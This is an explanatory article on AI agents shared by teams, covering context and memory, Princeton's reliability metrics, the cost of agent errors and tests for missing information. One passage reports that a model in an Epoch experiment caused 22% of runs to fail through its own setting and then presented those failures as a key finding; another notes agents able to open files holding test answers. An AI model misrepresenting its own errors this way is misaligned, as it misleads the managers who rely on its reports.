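# AI agents that act for teams: getting the context right and keeping errors from spreading

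## What shared agents are and what they need to know

A shared agent is an AI system that several people use and that acts for a team, with common instructions, memory and access to tools. Companies use shared agents to answer staff questions, review software requests, write to sales prospects and prepare the monthly accounts. An *agent* here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, such as search, email or a database. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply.

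Because these agents send messages and change records, their mistakes have effects outside the conversation. An agent might send a customer the wrong price or a ticket to the wrong department. This can happen without an attacker or any ill intent by the agent. The agent may have done sensible work with the wrong information, so its results depend heavily on which information reaches it and how.

### From language model to agent

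A language model learns a great deal of general knowledge in training, but not facts specific to one firm, such as the discount it allows this month. The model has to be given those facts as text when it does the work. That text is part of the *context*, which is everything the model takes in when the agent acts: instructions, documents, records, memory and earlier messages. The *context window* is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Even a large window will not hold all of a company's documents, emails and tickets, so the agent works from a selection in each run.

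The selecting and the acting happen in a loop. One of the agents in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) is a Software Reviewer, which checks employees' requests for software against approved tools and policies, recommends next steps and files a ticket with the IT department when necessary. An agent with that job would typically work like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a first context: the standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool.
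2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that asks, for instance, for a search of the company's policies on design software.
3. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context.
4. Working from the longer context, the model either calls another tool or writes its recommendation.
5. If the request needs a ticket, the model calls the ticketing tool, and a new record appears in the IT department's system.

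The third step is *retrieval*, a search that puts documents into the context. Retrieval usually returns the passages that best match the query, but a good match can still be out of date. An old policy page and its replacement match a question about the policy almost equally well. If the search misses the right page, the model can still write a fluent answer without it.

Tools that read and tools that write carry different risks. A search changes only the information the agent has to work with, while sending an email, opening a ticket or editing a customer record changes something other people rely on.

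*Memory* is what an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. The mechanism can be simple. Asana, which makes project-management software, sells agents called AI Teammates, and its *AI Agents Built for Teams* (2026) describes their memory as essentially a list of text facts, each linked to the task or other object it concerns. When a user corrects the agent, the correction can go onto the list and re-enter the context window on a later turn. The agent "learns" in that sense, but the underlying model doesn't change. Users can read every entry on the agent's profile, which helps, but a wrong entry will look much like a right one to anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

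### What changes when a team shares one

OpenAI announced its workspace agents on April 22, 2026. They became generally available on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans on May 22, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. They run in the cloud on Codex, the company's system for coding agents, so they keep working after the person who started them logs off. They succeed custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions, which OpenAI is now retiring. The main difference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, is that the new agents serve teams rather than individuals. In September 2026, OpenAI added team tasks, which are recurring jobs whose instructions colleagues can edit together. It also added a version of ChatGPT that people can address by name in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

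The person who asks an ordinary chatbot a question also reads the answer, and has some chance of noticing that it is wrong. With a shared agent, however it is started, the person who wrote the instructions, the person who triggered the run and the person who relies on the result may be three different people. A workspace agent, for example, can start on a schedule, such as every Friday. In Slack, it can respond to every message in a channel or only when someone mentions it. Another program can also start it, but according to OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, that program receives only an acknowledgment and cannot fetch the agent's response the same way.

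OpenAI's accounting team has an agent that prepares parts of the month-end close, the process of settling a company's books for the month. The agent drafts journal entries, reconciles the balance sheet and analyzes variances (differences between expected and actual figures). OpenAI reports that it finishes in minutes but doesn't give an error rate. The agent also produces workpapers that show its inputs and control totals, so an accountant can review its work. These workpapers provide a form of *provenance*, the record of which source and which step a piece of information came from. The Software Reviewer also needs to provide provenance, because a recommendation to refuse a request is hard to judge without the policy behind it.

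Correcting a shared agent in conversation may not correct it for the whole team. OpenAI says agents improve as teams use them, partly because they remember what they learn from people's guidance and corrections. But OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that the agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and that nothing carries over between the two. If one salesperson tells the agent in ChatGPT that a price has changed, the correction doesn't reach a colleague's runs or the sales channel in Slack. To change what everybody gets, someone has to edit the instructions, files or source documents that all the runs share.

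Asana instead has a defined group of people, often a team, manage an AI Teammate's knowledge and guidance together. Anyone who can view the task a memory came from can also see the memory. Under this design, a correction can presumably spread further, whether it is right or mistaken.

Access to documents also varies from run to run. The builder of a workspace agent can have it use either each person's own account for an app or a shared one. In Slack it can only use a shared account, because Slack cannot pause a run while each user logs in. With personal accounts, two colleagues who ask the same agent the same question may get different answers because one of them can open a folder that the other cannot. An AI Teammate likewise never has more access than the person who triggers it. This rule is sensible for privacy, but a manager with wide access who tests the agent learns little about what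 a new hire will get.

Both companies let people stop an action before it happens. An OpenAI workspace agent asks for approval by default before it writes to another system, for example to send an email or edit a spreadsheet. Its builder can change the setting to "Never ask" or set approvals for each action. Builders can also restrict the action itself, for example by letting the agent send email only to addresses at one company. Asana requires a user's explicit approval before any privacy-sensitive action. An approval is one kind of *gate*, a check that work must pass before the next step may use it. Both products also keep a *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls, results and changes, which people can check if something goes wrong.

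### Why reliability, context and shared work belong together

The claim to examine is that a shared agent is useful only if it acts reliably, that acting reliably requires the right context, and that a mistake in one step of a shared workflow becomes another step's input.

*Reliability* means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent does its work, and how limited the harm is when it fails, so it differs from average accuracy. Some evidence suggests that companies treat it as a condition of use. Asana cites a 2026 report by Camunda, a maker of process-automation software, in which only 11% of uses of AI agents had reached production and trust was the top barrier. Both companies sell products that are supposed to remove that barrier, so the figure deserves some caution. Less reliable agents can also be useful. An agent that drafts emails for a salesperson to read and send can save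 time even if one draft in five is poor, as long as the poor ones are quick to spot. Reliability matters much more when the agent acts on its own, or when checking its work takes about as long as doing it.

Context can fail in two ways. *Missing context* is information that the task requires but the agent does not have when it acts. *Stale context* is information that was correct until something newer replaced it. Stale context may be the more troublesome of the two, because the agent's search still finds an answer and a document to cite. Reliable work requires the right context, but that isn't enough, because an agent with the right page can still misread a table or skip an exception. However, a firm that blames the model for every mistake will overlook those caused by bad context, which a better model would repeat.

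The third part of the claim concerns *workflows*. A workflow is a series of steps, done by people or agents, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A *handoff* is the point at which one person or agent passes work, information or authority to another. Rippling, a software company and OpenAI customer, has a sales agent that researches accounts, summarizes recorded calls and posts a brief on every deal in the team's Slack room. In a testimonial published by OpenAI, Rippling's Ankur Bhatt says the agent replaces work that took sales reps five to six hours a week. Reps presumably spent some of that time reading call notes, and a rep who has read the notes can spot errors in a brief more easily than a colleague who reads only the brief.

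An agent can also reuse its own results. OpenAI includes "generated artifacts", the files and reports that an agent has made, among the data that a workspace agent can access. An error in last month's report could therefore carry over into this month's. Several agents or steps can also fail together because of a *common cause*, a single fault such as an outdated page. Each can pick up the error from the same source without another agent passing it on.

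### A discount that changed, and five kinds of context

An invented firm has a sales agent that writes and sends quotes. The firm cuts the agent's maximum discount from 20% to 10% but leaves up the old wiki page, which gives 20%. The agent sends 10 quotes a working day, each for $10,000 before any discount. The firm also runs a finance agent and a support agent, which read the same customer records as the sales agent. This setup is ordinary, and outdated pages have caused real incidents.

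To write a single quote properly, the sales agent needs several different sorts of information.

| Kind of context | What it covers | Example for the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How things are | The list price is $10,000 |
| Rules | What the firm requires or forbids | No discount above 10% |
| Status of decisions | Whether a choice is a proposal, in force or out of date | The cut to 10% has taken effect and replaces the 20% limit |
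| Who may do what | Which person or agent has authority for an action | Whether a sales manager may grant an exception, and whether the agent may |
| Purpose of the task | What the work is for | Whether the quote is meant to win a new customer or to give an existing one a figure for next year's budget |

Facts are the easiest to supply, because a company usually keeps them in a database that the agent can query. Rules tend to be in documents. The status of a decision is harder to find, because people may have made the decision in a meeting or chat thread without updating the document. In the invented firm, the wiki page states a rule clearly but doesn't show that it has lapsed, so an agent that retrieves the page may treat the rule as current. It would help if the firm had named a *source of record*, the one system whose entry counts as correct when copies disagree. Without one, an agent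 that finds both 20% and 10% has no firm basis for choosing between them.

An agent's authority is easy to confuse with its access. The sales agent may be able to email a quote at any discount, just as a junior employee could, but the firm's approval rules determine whether it may promise a customer 15%. Technical permissions enforce those rules only where someone has turned them into settings. For instance, restricting which addresses the agent can write to doesn't limit the discount it can offer.

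Purpose is the kind of context people are least likely to write down, because colleagues usually pick it up from the conversation around a task. An agent that knows it may take up to 10% off a price still doesn't know whether to offer a discount or how large to make it. A customer who wants a figure for next year's budget may need no discount, while a hesitant new customer may need the full 10%, but the agent could receive the same request, "Please send them a quote," in both cases.

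## Judging whether an agent is reliable enough for the work

Even with the right price and discount limit in its context, the sales agent will get some quotes wrong. Before the firm lets it send quotes, someone needs to know how often it makes errors, whether the errors follow a pattern, and how much damage they do. Most published tests of agents measure only how often errors occur. The testers run each task once and report the percentage solved, which is the agent's average accuracy.

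Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out a fuller procedure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must show that a system is dependable before anyone uses it.

### How to test an agent

The procedure starts from a set of tasks with known answers. A firm could use past cases, such as quotes that a sales manager has already approved. The testers then do the following:

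1. Run every task several times under identical conditions. The Princeton group used five runs.
2. Reword each request without changing its meaning, and run it again. The group had a language model write five versions of each, with the typos and half-sentences of real users.
3. Disturb the tools. Some calls time out or return an error, dates change format and fields change names.
4. Ask the agent, once it has finished, how confident it is in the result on a scale from 0 to 100.
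5. Check the trace against a list of rules and grade the severity of each violation. The group used another language model as the judge, which saves a great deal of labor but adds that model's own mistakes.

An agent must not be able to find the answers to the test it is given. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website describes a test in which agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, or look it up on a site that hosted the whole test. A sales agent tested on old requests could likewise find the original quote in the customer's record.

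The results go into scores between 0 and 1 on four dimensions. *Consistency* is how far repeated runs agree. Its most important part is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that it fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An earlier preprint used a formula that gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so its figures are not comparable with the current ones. The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

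An agent can be consistently wrong. A sales agent that always reads the outdated wiki page will allow 20% in all five runs and score 1 for consistency. If the testers took their answer key from the same page, the agent's accuracy will look perfect too.

*Robustness* compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% after rewording scores 72/80, or 0.9, for robustness to wording. Robustness to wording matters more for shared agents than for personal ones, because the person who builds an agent learns which phrasing works, but colleagues who use it later haven't had that practice.

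*Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence is any guide to its results. The main measure is the Brier score, in a version where higher is better:

1 − the average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks scores 0.80 if it claims complete confidence every time. If it answers "80%" every time, it scores 0.84 and is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but its answers don't help anyone pick out the failures. If it gives 95% for its successes and 30% for its failures, it scores 0.98, and a firm could send its low-confidence cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure this ability to tell successes from failures, called *discrimination*, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

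*Safety* has a narrow meaning here, namely how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several, only the worst counts. Two high-severity violations in 100 tasks therefore give a score of 0.98, yet at that rate an agent that sends ten quotes a day would commit one about once a week. The Princeton group averages three dimensions into its overall reliability score but leaves out the fourth, safety, because an average would hide rare disasters. Testing can also miss them. An agent could get through 250 different tasks without a severe violation and still have a true rate of a little over 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

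### Two agents that are both 80% accurate

Suppose the invented firm tests two sales agents on old requests, and each gets 80% of the quotes right. One agent is steady and always gets the same 80% right and fails on the rest, which are requests for multi-year contracts. The other is erratic, with an 80% chance of getting each quote right.

Two other measures help show the difference. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. With five independent runs, the erratic agent has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

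| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The erratic agent's score of 0.36 assumes a large number of runs. A test with few runs per task makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With only five runs per task, this agent would succeed all five times on about a third of the tasks by luck, and its measured score would average about 0.49.

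pass@5 is the right measure when someone can recognize a good result among several attempts, as programmers can when they have automatic tests for their code. A customer sees only one quote, from whichever run happened to produce it. If five customers send the same request, pass^5 is the chance that all of them get a correct quote.

At ten quotes a day, either agent produces about two wrong ones. The firm can give multi-year contracts to a salesperson and leave the other eight requests to the steady agent. Any of the erratic agent's ten quotes may be wrong, so someone has to read them all. The steady agent is also easier to repair, because a tester can reproduce its failures. All this depends on recognizing the difficult requests in advance. If the failures had nothing visible in common, the firm would know which old requests the agent fails on but not which new ones.

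The erratic agent's one advantage over the steady agent is that repeated runs can improve its accuracy. If the firm runs it five times on each request and takes the majority answer, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, as long as the agent's errors are independent. But five runs cost five times as much, and the firm has to take the vote before anything goes out to the customer.

### What the Princeton tests found

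Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent has to follow company policy while it changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

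Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges make the lag in reliability look somewhat larger than it is, because robustness makes up a third of the reliability index and even the worst agent scores 0.84 on it, which leaves little room for improvement. The gap to a perfect overall reliability score still falls from 0.31 to 0.13.

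The consistency scores are better evidence that a more capable agent isn't necessarily more reliable. The least accurate agent and one with 71.1% accuracy both score 0.72. The least accurate agent scores higher on outcome consistency alone, at 0.80 against 0.71, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents also chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied the order, which makes a trace harder to audit.

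The agents coped well with failed tool calls and less well with reworded requests. Most agents score close to 1 when tool calls fail, while scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. The tool-failure test was fairly gentle, though. It put a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software itself retries each faulty call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would fail permanently.

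Agents' stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but not much better at identifying individual failures. Discrimination on the leaderboard ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which solved 80.0% of tasks, has the lowest. Its Brier score was 0.81, and it would have scored better by stating 80% confidence on every task. On τ-bench, only the confidence scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped even modestly to identify failures. A firm that plans to review only the cases an agent marks as doubtful should first test whether the agent fails more often on those cases.

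The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but their most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for a firm that wants an agent to handle prices.

Four of the models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, came out after the group's first round of tests. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker had no results for newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The group used a single software setup for each benchmark and, where it could, turned off the randomness in how models choose words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones it tested.

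### Newer models on real work

Epoch AI, a research organization, tests newer models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and plans for experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each model got about as much context as a new hire, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

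In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the graders judged AI models by the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, Astra set an output limit that was too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a manager who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

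The November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high rank on that index therefore doesn't show that a firm can hand its work to the model.

Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so its task set gets harder over time. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The scores therefore understate how much work an agent could take over. A single attempt per task also can't show whether an agent is consistent.

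### Will rising accuracy settle the matter?

Accuracy is improving so quickly that a firm might reasonably skip the extra measurements and wait for a better model. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. The leaderboard gives this view some support, since the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. They overlap partly because the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy.

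Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect agents, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep introducing harder tests as models improve. As long as agents are imperfect, two that are equally accurate can fail in very different ways.

An agent with an average accuracy of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is the score of an agent with the same chance of success on every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. So once an agent solves 99% of a firm's own tasks, measuring outcome consistency separately adds very little information. It adds a lot at lower accuracy. For example, two agents on the leaderboard solve 50.3% and 52.8% of tasks, but their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.73.

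High accuracy doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures can do. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks, those failures could be misspelled names or deleted customer records. An agent can also break a rule while reaching the correct result, for instance by changing the right booking without checking who is asking. Better models may eventually make the consistency test unnecessary for routine tasks, but a firm would still need to check how serious the remaining failures are.

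### When an unreliable agent still pays

Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. Whether that holds for a particular job depends on how much damage the errors do and how long they take to find.

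For an agent that works unattended, the average gain per task is

time saved − running cost − (error rate × cost of an error)

with the time saved converted into money. Suppose a salesperson costs the invented firm $60 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write a quote. The agent saves $20 a quote and costs $1 to run. A quote with 20% off instead of 10% gives away $1,000 if the customer accepts it, and if one customer in four accepts, the average wrong quote costs $250. At an error rate of 20%, the firm loses $31 on every quote the agent sends. It breaks even only if the error rate falls to 7.6%.

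Having a salesperson review each draft takes four minutes and costs $4. If the reviewer catches nine errors in ten and rewrites those quotes from scratch at $20 each, the average error costs $43 instead of $250, because most errors never reach a customer. The gain is $20 − $1 − $4 − (0.2 × $43), or $6.40 a quote. With this review, an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time saves money, and so would one with an error rate of up to about 35%.

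| How the firm uses the agent | Gain or loss per day, at ten quotes |
|---|---|
| Either agent, unattended on all ten | −$310 |
| Erratic agent, with a person reviewing all ten | +$64 |
| Steady agent, unattended on eight, with a person writing the two multi-year quotes | +$152 |

Although the two agents have the same average accuracy, the steady one is worth more than twice as much as the erratic one because the firm can avoid the steady agent's errors without reading every draft.

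In this example, the gain from using the erratic agent disappears if each check takes more than about ten minutes, which is half the time it takes to write the quote. That could easily happen if the reviewer has to look up the customer's contract and the current discount limit each time. An agent with an error rate below about 2% would save more without the review, though where to place checks depends on more than this comparison.

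In late 2025, AI models produced work that was usable without edits on roughly 65% of tasks, according to an MIT study that Fortune covered in *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026). Their chance of reaching the study's top grade, "superior", never passed 50%. A 35% failure rate is right at the break-even point for the reviewed quotes. But many drafts that fall short need only a few edits, which take less work than a full rewrite, and models have improved since then.

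Running costs can matter as much as errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents. Those tasks were probably much larger than a sales quote, but $31 would cancel the saving on any task that takes a $60-an-hour employee less than half an hour. At the same rates, testing an agent on 50 tasks with five runs each would cost about $10 with the cheaper model and $7,750 with the more expensive one.

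The stronger models on that benchmark also made errors that were harder to notice. They met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by comparing several sources. Such errors can reduce the gain from reviewed work even when there are fewer of them. Suppose the firm switches to a model with an error rate of 10% instead of 20%, but the reviewer now catches only half of the errors instead of nine in ten. The gain falls from $6.40 to $1.50 a quote.

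## Finding out what the agent has not been told

Before the invented firm pays for a better model, it needs to find out which of its wrong quotes come from missing information. Information can get lost at five points between the person who knows it and the agent's answer.

| Where it gets lost | How the failure looks from outside | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | A confident, tidy result that an experienced colleague rejects at once | Ask that colleague how they knew, then search every system for it | Write it into the source of record |
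| It exists, but the agent can't open it | The agent succeeds for one person and fails for another, or reports a missing document | Run the task from an account with wider access | Grant access, or copy the one necessary fact to a place the agent can read |
| The agent can open it, but doesn't retrieve it | The agent cites a similar but wrong document | Look for the right document in the trace, then rerun with its name in the request | Clearer titles, better search, or an instruction that names the source |
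| The agent retrieves it, but doesn't use it | The trace contains the right passage and the result contradicts it | Rerun with only that passage and the request | Shorter context, an automatic check of the rule, or another model |
| The agent uses another department's definition | The figures are right but don't match another team's | Have the agent state its definition, then recompute with the other one | Put the definition into the instructions |

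Information that nobody wrote down leaves the fewest clues that it is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes an agent that lacked two undocumented rules about how parts of a program work together. The agent submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Its trace contained no search for the rules and no sign of doubt, because nothing it could read indicated that they existed.

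When an agent can't access a document that exists, it can at least report that the document is missing. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an agent drafting a fee letter noticed that a commitment letter was missing from its files. It planned to mention this prominently and wrote the draft anyway, although another agent on its team had the letter.

An agent may also have access to the right record and never find it. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers and asked agents questions about it. One question was how large a service credit (a discount for poor service) the company owed a customer, Dovewood Analytics. The contract record gives 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up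 to 15. Dovewood had four such months, so it was owed the maximum of 15%. All 12 agents had access to the call, but only 10 of their 36 runs were correct.

Better search won't help if the right passage already reached the context. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses two labels to separate missing information from failure to use it. The first label is whether the documents are enough to infer the answer, and the second is whether the model answered correctly, declined to answer or got it wrong. A wrong answer from sufficient documents is a failure to use them.

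Differences in definition are hard to spot because each figure is correct under the definition used to produce it. In the invented firm, sales might count a company as a customer once it signs, and finance only once it pays. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly table before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

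An agent can miss information it needs for a task when that information is spread across several sources. An agent that decides whether to post an invoice may need to know the policy, who is responsible and how the firm handles exceptions. In the purchasing example in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), no single source contains all three.

### The add-and-rerun test

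Most of the tests in the table are versions of one procedure, which adds the item the agent seems to have lacked and checks whether the result changes. *DoVer* (2025) uses the same idea to debug teams of agents, by turning each suspected cause of a failure into an edit and rerunning the task with it. For a single failed task, the steps are:

1. Save the request, the trace and the documents as they were. Set up test copies of the tools, so that no customer receives another quote.
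2. Check the trace for the suspected item. If it is already there, the agent had the information and didn't use it.
3. Rerun the task unchanged, say ten times, and count the correct results.
4. Add the item to the request, change nothing else, and rerun the task ten more times.
5. Compare the two counts.
6. If the item helped, take it out of the request and restore it one stage earlier, for instance by opening the folder it is in. Rerun again to find out where it got lost.

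The unchanged reruns are necessary because agents often produce a different result the second time. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. A plain rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. But few of the other reruns succeeded. Starting over, with or without feedback on the failed attempt, fixed at most 6.9% of the failures within three tries. The erratic sales agent would be more misleading than these systems because it gets four out of five reruns right without any repair.

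For long tasks, *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a stricter control. The tester restores the run to the step before the suspected mistake, then compares what happens after the original action with what happens after a different one.

Suppose the invented firm's finance department announced the 10% discount limit in a memo, which is in a folder the sales agent can't open. The agent has sent a quote with 20% off, and its trace contains only the old wiki page. The firm tests the agent in four conditions.

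| Condition | Correct quotes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 |
| The request states that the limit is now 10% and replaces the 20% on the wiki | 9 |
| The agent can open finance's folder | 2 |
| The agent can open the folder, and its instructions name the memo | 9 |

Only one unchanged run came out right, and in that run the agent happened to offer just 10%. Adding the sentence raises the number of correct runs from 1 to 9. If the sentence made no difference, chance would divide ten successes this unevenly only about once in 900 tests. Three runs per condition would be too few, because if three of the six runs succeeded, chance alone would put all three in the same condition one time in ten.

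Opening the folder to the agent barely helps, because its search still returns the wiki page first. The firm also has to tell the agent where to find the current limit, or correct the wiki page. The 40 runs cost $40, less than a fifth of the cost of an average wrong quote.

A result that doesn't improve is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack several items it needs, in which case adding only one changes nothing. The tester can add every suspected item at once and, if the result improves, remove them one at a time.

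### Guessing, asking and refusing

An agent that lacks information can guess, ask someone or decline the task. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, what an error costs and what an answer costs. In the invented firm, a wrong quote costs $250 on average. A question that takes a salesperson five minutes to answer costs $5, so guessing is cheaper only if the guess has less than a 2% chance of being wrong. Declining costs $20, because a salesperson then has to write the quote. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should guess only when the chance of an error is below 8%.

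This calculation needs a fair estimate of the chance of error, but in the Princeton tests, agents' stated confidence predicted individual failures only weakly. Shared agents add another difficulty, because the person who triggered the run may not know the answer. When an agent runs on a schedule, there may be nobody to ask unless its builder has named someone.

### Do agents notice the gap?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, prepared seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the working information (such as which file to use) or the rules were vague or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four *harnesses* (the software around the model), for a total of 20,160 runs.

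| Version of the task | Agent finished | Agent kept the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Working information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When agents weren't given the rules, they finished as often as before but broke the rules almost every time. The sales agent's 20% quote is the same kind of failure, because the work looks complete and nothing signals an error. Violations were easy, though, because the tasks included tools that the rules forbade. An agent can't be expected to follow a rule it has no way of knowing, but it could still ask whether there is one.

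Agents seldom asked the user for missing information. In three of the four harnesses, only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with vague or missing information included a question to the user, compared with 26.6% in the fourth. The agents received no replies in the test, but Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the rules were missing. A firm should therefore write its rules into the instructions rather than count on the agent to ask about them.

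GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five models when information was vague or missing. A team whose members write short, hasty requests could pick the wrong model if it tests only with carefully written ones.

Newer models are much better at asking for missing information when they have been told that someone can provide it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions. An agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those gaps. In April 2026, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On Scale Labs' current HiL-Bench leaderboard, which covers both kinds of task, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores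 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%.

Some of that rise may come from changes to the test, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, has gone from 24% to 38%. The conditions also favor the agent, because the instructions tell it to ask when it is stuck, and the simulated colleague is always available and never wrong.

The best time to ask depends on what is missing. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at set points during a run. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through had a pass@3 of 78%, close to the 80% with complete instructions. Learning it 30% of the way through lowered pass@3 to 50%, and by 70% it was too late to help. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. But agents can't settle everything at the start. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps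 in database tasks when it could explore the database, and only 11% when it had just the task description. It makes sense for agents to settle the goal before starting and ask about data when they find a gap.

A sentence in the instructions can change how often an agent asks questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was very busy. The number of questions fell from 266 to 124 over 300 runs. The improvement from asking, on a measure of partial progress, also fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

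Asking more questions doesn't always produce better work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to choose its questions matched GPT-5's success rate on programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. GPT-5's extra questions took up the user's time and added irrelevant text to the context.

### Why supplying everything doesn't work

Long contexts make models less accurate, which is a drawback of giving agents every document that could matter when they don't reliably ask for information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. It fell even when the added text was mostly blank space, so distracting content can't be the whole explanation.

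*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Every model was less accurate with the longer context, and most made up more answers. For GLM 4.5 Air, the share of made-up answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. The effect is probably smaller for today's leading models. A firm can measure it on its own agent by running the add-and-rerun test in reverse, adding 50 pages of unrelated policy to a task that the agent usually gets right.

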